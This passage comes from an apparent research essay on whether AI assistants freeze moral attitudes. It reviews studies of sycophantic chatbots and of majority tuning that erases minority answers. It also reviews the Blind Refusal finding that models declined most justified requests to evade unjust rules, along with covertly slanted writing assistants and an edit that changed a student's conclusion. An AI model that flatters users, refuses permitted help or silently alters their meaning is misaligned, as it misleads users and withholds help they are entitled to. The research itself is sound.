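Even if an assistant agrees with the man, his sister could still object tomorrow. The assistant's agreement removes that friction permanently only if he then doesn't talk to her or doesn't listen to her.

Ibrahim and colleagues have the best evidence on this. In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally take it to, then discussed it with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand. Both effects were small, about 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations.

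The researchers then followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Three groups talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a fourth group had no AI. Each person in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters in which they were considering or had already done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone.

By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for people with the neutral AI. The sycophantic group was also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. The two groups scored almost the same on intellectual humility, meaning a willingness to accept that one may be wrong.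 If three weeks of agreement had made people less open to correction, the sycophantic group should have scored lower.

Three weeks is short, so these results don't rule out slower effects. They suggest that people's confidence in their friends as advisers may change before their behaviour does. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Compared with people who chose the others, they didn't find their chosen AI's advice more useful, but they more often said that it understood them best.

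As a rough calculation, suppose that without AI, everyone who has a quarrel takes it to a friend who objects, and 75% then apologize, the same rate as among people who talked to the critical AI in Cheng's experiments. If an agreeable assistant replaces the friend in one quarrel out of five, and only half of those people apologize, the overall rate falls to 70%. That would be a real but modest loss to families, and it would be smaller if many of the friends would have agreed anyway.

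### From family quarrels to public morality

The studies by Cheng and Ibrahim are about how people treat those around them. They are weak evidence about attitudes to slavery, hens or same-sex marriage, partly because the friction in the two cases comes from opposite directions.

On r/AmITheAsshole, a crowd applies today's norms to someone who has broken them, so an assistant that sides with the poster weakens those norms rather than freezing them. Moral reform usually starts with a few people who object to something the crowd accepts. For example, a white woman in Alabama in 1955 might have invited a Black colleague to dinner, been condemned by her whole family, and asked whether she was wrong. An agreeable assistant would have taken her side against the prevailing morality, and most people today would be glad it did.

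So sycophancy supports whatever the person asking already thinks, whether that attitude is old or new. An assistant that tells both sides of a dispute they did nothing wrong would reassure the niece as well as her uncle. But this even-handedness still helps the existing morality, because only reformers need to change people's minds. Suppose 90% of people think cages are fine and 10% think they are wrong. If assistants make everyone 20% less likely to change their mind, each group loses fewer members to the other. As long as more people would have moved toward reform than away from it, this slows the reform.

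Only a few experiments on sycophancy have looked at public questions. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss four polarized political issues with chatbots. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models had no effect, but models the researchers had made openly sycophantic or the opposite produced some shifts. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI can make political views more extreme. The two descriptions are compatible, but the first is more relevant to the assistants people use. Polarization, including a move toward more extreme views, doesn't by itself mean that attitudes have frozen.

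### Is the lost friction worth keeping?

Critics can say that much friction is just hostile. In *ELEPHANT*, one person tells a poster who kept asking a woman out that his behaviour "looks desperate and creepy". That bluntness may have done him good, but aimed at a gay man in a town that disapproves, it mostly teaches him to keep quiet. The critical AI in Cheng's experiments was polite, according to Scientific American, so the experiments compare agreement with about the best kind of criticism a person could hope for. They don't measure how much people learn from being mocked by their relatives, and an assistant that replaced only that mockery would do little harm to moral progress.

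Private agreement might even help reform. Granovetter's riot stalled because one person was waiting for two others to join. Suppose the crowd are villagers who privately think cages are wrong, and each counts the assistant that agreed with her as one more person on her side. The villager who was waiting for two others now needs only one, so she speaks up, and the rest of the village follows one by one. Agreement might also help a small minority stay consistent. People who hide their views because they think they are alone would gain the most.

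I find this plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, and some of the evidence above goes against it. In Ibrahim's experiment, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI felt less need to discuss their problem with anyone else. A villager who has had a satisfying talk with her assistant about the hens may feel the same and never mention them to a neighbour. And if most conversations pull people toward the middle, as Conlon and Schwardmann found, she might come away thinking the cages aren't so bad.

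Age may matter more than any of this. Most lasting change in moral attitudes seems to happen when people are young, yet Ibrahim's team and Conlon and Schwardmann recruited adults, and the average participant in Cheng's experiments was 38. Ibrahim and colleagues report that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults use chatbots for personal support. Nearly a third of American teenagers say they have talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. If agreeable assistants do slow moral change, the effect would probably show up first in young people who are still working out what they think about subjects such as animals, religion and sex. Detecting it would require following them for years to see whether new arguments still change their minds.

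## What happens to reformers when a model is tuned to the majority?

An agreeable assistant sides with whoever is asking, including reformers. But most people who ask about eggs don't say what they think of caging hens, so the assistant has no opinion to agree with and gives the kind of answer that raters preferred during training. When developers pool many raters' judgements, the most widely preferred answer can crowd out the others. This is majority tuning, and it matters for moral change because nearly every reform starts as a minority view.

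### How a minority answer disappears

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the question "Is it all right to buy eggs from caged hens?" Answer A says that cages are a normal way to farm. Answer B says that cages are cruel and people should stop buying the eggs. Eighty raters prefer A. The formulas, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out, then work like this:

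1. As with the Bristol raters, an 80–20 split puts A about 1.39 points ahead. The odds of 4 to 1 mean that e^(r(A) − r(B)) equals 4, so the gap is ln 4. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because a gap of that size still records that a fifth of the raters disagreed.

2. Training then raises the reward, less the penalty for departing from the original model, whose weight is β. The ideal mix multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

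3. The odds of A over B are therefore the original odds multiplied by 4^(1/β).

If the original model gave both answers equally often, a penalty weight of 1 keeps the raters' 80–20 split. A weight of 0.1 produces odds of 4^10, or 1,048,576 to 1, so the merchant's assistant would have given the other answer only about once in a million times. With no penalty, a majority of 51% would be enough to remove B completely.

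The same formula gives B's share of the answers for other levels of support:

| Raters who prefer B | B's share, weight 1 | B's share, weight 0.5 | B's share, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 1 in 6 trillion |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 1 in a million |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |

With a low weight, the model's answers flip when support passes 50%. In 1959 about two-thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, rejected women's suffrage, and in 1971 about two-thirds of them, still all men, accepted it. An assistant tuned to the opinions of 1959 with a weight of 0.1 would have favoured suffrage in about one answer in a thousand. Retuned in 1971, it would have opposed suffrage about as rarely. If it had been retuned in between, when support reached 45%, only about 12% of its answers would have been in favour.

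An assistant that keeps getting new data leaves a reform out of its answers while the reformers are trying to grow from 5% to 45%, then supports it in nearly every answer once they no longer need the help. If the reformers would have won a majority anyway, the assistant delays the reform. If they needed to be heard to grow, it could freeze attitudes, especially since committed minorities seem to need about a quarter of a group before the rest follow.

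These figures describe the ideal result of training on two separate answers. In practice, developers often stop before reaching that result, and they reward other qualities too. One answer can also contain both views. If the reply raters like most says that cages are common but that many people think them cruel, everyone who asks will see the minority view.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues coined the term "preference collapse" for the loss of minority answers, a problem that remains even when the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight of 1. The result of tuning depends partly on the original model, which rarely gives two answers equally often. Suppose the original model learned from old text and gives answer B only 1% of the time. If 20% of raters prefer B, a model tuned with a weight of 1 gives B about 0.25% of the time.

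Now suppose the reformers have won over 60% of raters to B. With the same weight, B's share rises only to about 1.5%, because the penalty holds the model close to its old text. With a weight of 0.1, it rises to 37%. No single weight helps reformers throughout, because a low weight hides their view while they are a minority, and a high one preserves the old view after they become the majority.

Xiao and colleagues tested how uneven the starting point is by using two small language models to generate pairs of answers to the same prompts. The original models nearly always assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains some of the imbalance, since every extra word makes an answer less probable, so their result may have little to do with opinions. They also cite a 2023 study of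 opinions by Shibani Santurkar and others, which found that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant view.

### How pooled ratings treat disagreement

Answers that divide people do badly even before this last stage of training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a standard reward model with enough data ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

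Suppose there are three answers about the hens. One defends cages, one condemns them and one is neutral.

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Defends | Neutral | Condemns |
| 40 | Condemns | Neutral | Defends |
| 15 | Neutral | Defends | Condemns |

The neutral answer beats the defence of cages 55 to 45 and the condemnation 60 to 40, so it averages 57.5. The defence averages 52.5, and the condemnation, which loses both comparisons 60 to 40, averages 40. The neutral answer therefore gets the highest reward, although only 15 raters ranked it first, and the condemnation gets the lowest, although 40 raters ranked it first.

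Activists would probably prefer the neutral answer to the defence of cages, particularly if it mentions their objection. But a user who reads it won't feel much pressure to reconsider. The neutral answer is also worse for defenders of cages than a defence would be, but this matters less to them, because people who feel no pressure will go on buying the eggs.

Halpern and colleagues write that many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training the reward model. An 80–20 split then looks the same as a 99–1 split, so the model can't learn that a fifth of people disagreed.

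Two recent results suggest that tuning a model to the majority discards a lot of information about people's views. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer, which picking a single winner hides. With only three judges per prompt, a majority can be just two people, so the exact figure isn't very informative. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) looked at survey questions asked in many countries. In 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. Models that simply answered the questions put too much weight on one option in those cases, but not on questions with a strong consensus.

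The effect on reformers also depends on which majority the model is tuned to. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models' opinions match those of liberal, educated, Western people more closely than those of other groups. It also reports that models predict minority raters' judgements badly even when they predict the majority's well. A gay rights campaigner in a conservative country might benefit, because most raters could agree with her even though her neighbours don't, but a reformer whose cause has little support among Western liberals would not.

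### When the reformers' view isn't offered

If tuning favours established views, models should tend to reject proposals for change when they have to choose. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this with 48 Swiss national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. He gave nine leading models the official summary of each proposal and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, which left eight models.

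Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40. Both rejected conservative proposals at least as often as progressive ones, so Barmettler describes them as averse to change rather than left- or right-wing. The other six voted yes about half the time. The models had agreed most with left-wing parties in a separate questionnaire about political positions, but most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties on the actual ballots. Part of the shift may come from the format, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the ballot only two.

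GPT-5.4 chose the winning side on 47 of the 48 proposals, including almost all the close ones. It may have memorized the results, which were in the news. Where Barmettler could compare votes from before and after a model's release, he found no significant drop in the match, but he had very few later votes. If memorization doesn't explain the match, the model sides with the majority on almost every issue, and it would oppose most reforms until a majority supported them.

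Switching to another assistant may not help the reformer much. On the questionnaire, leading models from different developers agreed with one another slightly more (92.3%) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%).

Officials may also miss minority views when they use AI to summarize public comments. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Zhu and others, who found that model-written summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives. Suppose 5,000 people write to a council about a new poultry shed and 300 of them object to the cages. If the summary covers only traffic and smell, councillors who rely on it won't know that anyone raised a moral objection.

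### When the reformers' language is softened

Reformers often use words that their contemporaries find offensive. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison, who started his newspaper in 1831 with a promise to be "as harsh as truth", called slaveholders "man-stealers". An AI assistant asked to improve one of his paragraphs might well have suggested "slave owners" instead. The Borda example applies to wording too, because a rater who agrees with Garrison will accept the milder phrase, while one who disagrees will mark down the harsher one.

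This effect has less evidence than the others, and most of it is indirect. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that systems for detecting offensive language were up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by other people. Those systems were simple filters rather than chatbots. In the experiments by Tsirtsis and others on AI editing, models shifted posts in a consistent direction even when told to keep the writer's meaning, but the researchers measured the position each post took, not how strongly it was worded.

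Softer language can help a cause. People tend to resent anyone who seems to be claiming moral superiority, and a farmer who would throw away a leaflet that calls cages "torture" may keep reading one that calls them "cramped". But the bigger loss is probably of words that change what people notice. Someone who says "man-stealer" instead of "slave owner" is claiming that owning a person is a kind of theft. If everyone's leaflets pass through the same few models, such claims could become rarer without anyone having decided against them.

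### When the assistant refuses to help

Many reforms have depended on people breaking rules. In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Claudette Colvin, a 15-year-old Black girl, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She and three other women sued, and in 1956 the federal courts struck down bus segregation in the city. Without women who had defied the rule, the courts would have had no such case to decide.

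Philosophers and activists have given several reasons why laws often change after people break them. Martin Luther King Jr. argued in 1963 that nonviolent direct action creates a tension that a community can no longer ignore. The philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Both were writing about open lawbreaking, but Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, made a similar case for quiet lawbreaking in a 2013 essay. He argued that if the police had enforced every law perfectly, nobody would have known from experience that marijuana or gay relationships could be harmless, and voters would have had little reason to legalize them.

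People also break good laws to resist reform. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school that a court had ordered to admit them. So the argument implies that an assistant that never helps people who think a rule is unjust would remove one of the ways people find out that a rule is bad, but it doesn't imply that an assistant should help everyone who thinks so.

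In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how often models help people get round rules. They use the term "blind refusal" for declining to help without regard to whether the rule deserves to be obeyed. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for such help, involving rules from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, landlords, schools and families. In some requests the rule was fair, while in the others there was a good reason to break it: the authority had no right to impose it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the case called for an exception. They threw out any case in which a politically moderate observer wouldn't immediately see the injustice.

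The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, and another model judged the replies. Two people checked 200 of its judgements and agreed with it almost perfectly on whether a reply had helped.

- Where there was a good reason to break the rule, models declined to help in 14,650 of 19,430 replies, or 75.4%. Where the rule was fair, they declined about 96% of the time.

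- The danger of the information explains only some of the refusals. When the researchers left out requests that needed knowledge someone could misuse, models still declined 59.6% of the time.

- In 57.5% of replies to the justified requests, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. More than half of the refusals included such a discussion, although the human checkers thought the judge was too generous in finding it.

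- Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 8% to 11% of the justified requests. Grok 4 helped with 58% of them, but also with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive rather than better at telling the two apart. Claude and Gemini models did best at weighing whether a rule was legitimate.

"Declined" includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested legal routes without doing what the user asked. The researchers also excluded requests for help with a complaint or a legal challenge, so the figures don't mean that assistants refuse reformers three times in four. Each model received each request only once. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that OpenAI's Codex shut him down when he was looking for online discussions of unjust rules, while Claude was reluctant but agreed to help after he answered its concerns.

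Pattison and colleagues tested only cases of obvious injustice, so their results probably look better than they would for real reformers, whose neighbours usually don't yet see the injustice. In 1850, for example, when federal law required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, a political moderate might well have thought that decent citizens should obey it.

These refusals come mainly from safety training and developers' rules rather than from the majority preferences of raters. Lazar suggests that training models to obey their own rules also leads them to try to make users obey whatever rules apply to those users. A developer could therefore completely fix the problems with majority tuning and still have an assistant that won't help a journalist get around a censor.

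A chatbot's refusal to help may not stop open defiance, since Colvin needed no advice to stay in her seat. Quiet evasion takes more know-how, which people have often found in public forums, where one person's answer helps the next. Pattison and colleagues worry that if people ask chatbots instead, the forums will stop growing while the chatbots withhold the advice.

### Minorities among AI agents

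Language models increasingly respond to one another as well as to people, for example when AI agents write, rate and recommend posts. If agents come to decide which arguments people see, reformers will first have to get the agents to select their arguments.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents play a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues used with people. The agents settled on shared conventions without central instruction, and small groups committed to a different convention could shift the whole population. As in the human version, the players had no stake in which name the group adopted.

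Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, used opinions instead of names. In each trial, 12 agents with different personas posted over six rounds about a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI-made content. Some saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes. The researchers fixed their plan in advance and ran 448 trials with seven open models.

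Across the four smaller models, the feed reduced the share of agents who stayed on the side their trial didn't favour by 3.9 percentage points. Most of this came from one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, where the fall was 12.5 points. Another showed no effect, and the average fall across the three larger models was 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Usman and Williamson conclude that the feed doesn't suppress minority views in all models. Their test is also an imperfect match for reformers, because every trial began with six agents on each side, so neither side started as a minority.

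The feed made the agents' wording slightly more alike in both groups of models. In a separate comparison, four accounts pushing the same argument persuaded the other agents no more reliably than one account did when the agents saw the same number of messages. A small campaign trying to persuade agents like these might therefore gain little from looking bigger than it is.

The largest of these experiments, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), used 168,480 agents based on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and recommended any it liked. Some agents chose independently, which showed how appealing each song was without social influence. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in one condition the most recommended songs were listed first. The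 researchers compared the results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded songs by unknown bands under similar conditions.

Agents that saw the counts followed the crowd more than people had. On average, their choices moved away from the independent ranking about nine times as far as people's when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when the popular songs came first. With the popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal did for all 13 models.

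In 15 of the 16 human groups in Music Lab, popularity also matched appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The agents showed no consistent improvement, and when popular songs came first, the average change was close to zero. If an unpopular moral argument is like a good song that started badly, people would eventually find it, while agents might keep recommending whatever was ahead at the start.

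Songs are very different from moral arguments, and Hashemi and colleagues note that their agents read lyrics while the human participants listened to music. More capable models also herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first, so herding may become less of a problem if that trend continues. These results are compatible with the naming game results. Agents that readily copy each other will keep an early leader in front, but they may also follow a few agents that refuse to copy.

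### Reformers can use assistants too

Majority tuning affects what a model says when nobody has asked for a particular view, but it has much less effect when a reformer says what she wants. If she asks for the strongest case against keeping hens in cages, raters comparing two drafts will mostly reward the better case, whatever their own views. An assistant can also do work she may never have been able to pay for, such as copywriting. At 10p a word, translating a 500-word leaflet into three languages would cost £150, which is a lot for five volunteers. An assistant can draft all three translations in a few minutes for almost nothing.

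Dissidents have already used AI to reduce their risk as well as their costs. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, a group of news organizations presented their reports through two computer-generated newsreaders, La Chama and El Pana, so that the authorities would have no presenter to arrest. The same year, Belarus's exiled opposition put forward an AI "candidate" for a parliamentary election in which real opponents couldn't safely stand. These cases show that dissidents find the tools useful, but not that the tools changed anyone's mind.

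The benefits vary by language and model. In Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four Swiss national languages on 47 of the 48 proposals. Mistral Large voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. It also refused 42% of the Romansh questions. A campaign in a small language may therefore get worse help, or a different political slant, depending on which model it can afford.

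Opponents of reform can use the same tools, and persuasion may also have less effect when it is easy to produce. Officials take notice of a thousand letters partly because a thousand people took the trouble to write. In 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Officials who expect machine-written letters have even more reason to ignore real ones. An assistant can help organize a boycott or strike but can't take part in one, and both are harder to fake than letters because people have to give something up.

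## Are people who use AI coming to think alike?

An AI model can lose minority views in training without its users losing theirs, so finding out whether people think more alike requires studying the users. Researchers have so far looked at how people write, which subjects they raise and what opinions they hold. People who rely heavily on AI write more alike, but the evidence on whether they raise more similar subjects is mixed. Assistants built to take one side can shift the opinions their users state, but nobody seems to have shown that AI has made a population's moral attitudes more alike.

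### Writing with the same assistant

Several experiments have found that people who write with AI produce more similar texts. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that readers found short stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from GPT-4, but those stories also resembled one another more. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha reported in 2025 that AI suggestions moved Indian writers toward Western styles. They had asked 118 people in India and the United States to write on subjects from their own cultures, with and without the suggestions.

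People could write in the same style and still disagree, so Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, also looked at the positions people took. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it for little or none of the text, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people without AI. Among the 27 who let it write a large part, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

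Neutral answers also tend to score best when developers pool ratings from people who disagree. The heavy users said their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written without AI, so a company that judged its assistant by satisfaction would see no problem.

A weakness of the experiment is that people chose how much to use the AI. Those without a firm opinion about money may have used it more, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would have avoided this problem, though the difference would probably have been smaller.

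Abdulhai and colleagues also tested a more careful way of using AI, in which a person writes the whole essay and asks only for edits. They took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Experts had commented on each draft, and the students had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models. The students' revisions had changed their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed them much more and mostly in the same direction, toward support for the cars. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them, because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, changed this to waiting "until we can implement them efficiently".

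The students never saw these versions and might have rejected them, but other evidence suggests that many people wouldn't. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and an AI turned each view into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, participants changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were tiny.

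For moral change, the loss of personal testimony may matter more than the loss of style. Essays by heavy AI users contained about half as many pronouns as essays by people without AI. People tended to argue from their own experience, while the AI-written essays used more statistics and expert opinion. Equiano's life story and the accounts by American women in the 1970s persuaded people because the tellers described what had happened to them. If a woman asks an assistant to improve her account of a flirtatious boss, it may replace her experience with general remarks about workplace culture.

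AI can also narrow the standards people use to judge things. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026, where a detection tool classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. They compared reviews of some 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by an AI. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher and focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. If reviewers keep using the same few models, authors will start writing for those standards. The study doesn't show that the reviewers themselves came to value reproducibility more, since some may barely have read the reviews they submitted.

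### What people talk about with ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues ran the largest study of whether real users' ideas are becoming more alike, to test the feedback loop in their mathematical model. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT's models. Four months of the GPT-4 records are missing. They removed 97,809 conversations whose openings matched many others, since these probably came from automated programs.

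The analysis had four steps:

1. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "spirituality". There were about 5.4 million in all.

2. Software arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and broad groups near the trunk. "Battery cages" and "free-range eggs" might share a small branch, while "battery cages" and "income tax" would meet only near the trunk.

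3. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers call these "value-laden".

4. The researchers measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. For each pair, they divided the size of the whole tree by the size of the smallest branch containing both, then averaged the results.

If T is the number of concepts in the tree and R is that average, the diversity score is 1 − log R / log T. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair met in a branch of 1,000, R would be 1,000 and the score would be 0.5. If half the pairs were that close and the rest were unrelated, the score would rise only to about 0.55. The score therefore drops a lot when some users' concepts bunch together, even if other users keep raising unrelated ones.

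Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that people may have used the two models for different work, but they don't think this fully explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

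They also checked whether trends changed sharply when the website switched to a new version of a model, by fitting one curve to the period before each switch and another to the period after. They had enough data for three updates, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5, and value-laden diversity turned downward at all three. The result was weakest for the later GPT-3.5 update, where only two of their six measures showed a significant fall and one pointed toward a rise.

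A population can become less varied just because different people join, so the researchers also followed the 1% of users who were most active. They tested whether each user's diversity fell as the number of past updates grew, after allowing for language, time, length of conversations and other differences. They used six measures, each with usable data on 181 to 272 people. All six pointed to a fall, but only two were significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if updates made no difference. The main measure, diversity in value-laden concepts, had a p-value of 0.07, and the other three ranged from 0.35 to 0.98. The six results come from largely the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

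### Why the WildChat results can't settle the cause

Studying what happens around the date of an update helps rule out slow changes, such as people gradually learning what ChatGPT is good for. It can't rule out other causes that arose at about the same time, such as an election or an influx of new users. The study also had no comparison group of people who didn't use ChatGPT, whose interests might have narrowed in the same months. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

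Even if the updates caused the drops, the feedback loop might not be responsible. The loop requires the new version to have learned from its users. But a new version also differs in other ways, such as the length of its answers or what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people type next. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomized trials, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

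The measure also records the subjects users raise rather than their attitudes. A user who wants help defending abortion and one who wants help condemning it both contribute the concept "abortion". If a country spent a year arguing about the treatment of hens, value-laden concepts would cluster around farming and cruelty and the score would fall, even though the argument would be a sign that moral attitudes were open to change. If everyone came to agree about hens but kept asking about a hundred other things, the score would hardly move.

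### A false alarm on Reddit

Research on whether AI makes people think alike can easily go wrong. Fengming Liu compared two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, and found that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026) reanalyzed the same 6 million comments in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that the result came mostly from the length of the comments.

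Liu's original method is common in this field. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that is supposed to capture its meaning. Researchers then compare the lists in pairs, and a score near 1 means two texts are very similar. But the software Liu used also gave longer texts more similar lists. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first ten words, then to longer excerpts of up to 150 words. The average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968, although the people and topics stayed the same. That increase is eight times the change Liu originally reported.

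Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their similarity score fell as the comments got shorter, so the trend over those years predicted a further fall. When the score levelled off instead, something seemed to have made conservatives more alike. Liu and Shu checked this by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any forum and any year. The replacements reproduced 81% of the gap between conservatives and liberals.

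Among comments of similar length, those from the two political camps became more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT came out. After 2022, comments within each camp were somewhat more alike than the 2021–22 trend predicted, with the smallest change among conservatives. Left-wing and right-wing users of the same forum changed almost in step from month to month, which suggests a cause specific to each forum rather than AI.

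Liu and Shu also found a false "ChatGPT effect" in 575,000 answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They think the risk is greatest in studies that follow texts over time or compare texts of different lengths. The problem doesn't apply directly to Qiu and colleagues' analysis of WildChat, which compared short concepts rather than whole messages. But one of Liu and Shu's warnings may apply. When they simulated their before-and-after test on data with no real change, 10% to 15% of runs still showed a "significant" change, two to three times the correct rate.

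### Opinions after writing with a slanted assistant

Experiments on opinions have clearer results, partly because researchers control which assistant each person gets. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) is the early landmark. Its 1,506 American participants each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

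People whose AI writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue in their posts that social media is good. An assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also influenced people's stated beliefs. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most users didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, called its suggestions unbalanced.

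*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others (*Science Advances*, March 2026), included 2,582 people in two experiments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. The roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions also shifted. Another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less, so the influence came partly from the writing itself.

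The second experiment is the most relevant to moral attitudes. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and weeks later had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified food or fracking. People with a slanted assistant moved toward its position, while those without one didn't move. Telling participants about the slant, either before or after they wrote, didn't make the shift smaller.

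One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions from what they have written. Another is that the suggestions bring some arguments to mind and leave others out. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers some support for the second. It examined 1,291 writing sessions and found that a positive assistant kept suggesting material on global connectivity, while a critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. These topics partly carried over into what people wrote.

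The experiments have two main limits. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts a month. They also deliberately made the assistants one-sided, while ordinary assistants usually have weaker slants.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the worry that many people using the same biased model could change a whole population's position. But if everyone moves half a point in the same direction, the population's position changes while people disagree as much as before. In Jakesch's survey, people who wrote alone split almost evenly between "good", "bad" and undecided, which gives an entropy of about 1.58 bits. If the 55% who didn't say "good" in the favourable group also split evenly, its entropy would be about 1.54 bits, less than 3% lower. Two groups using assistants with opposite slants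 would move further apart.

### Pulling people together or leaving them where they are

Majority tuning seems likely to bring people's views closer together, and sycophancy to leave them where they are. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to measure differences within groups and between groups separately.

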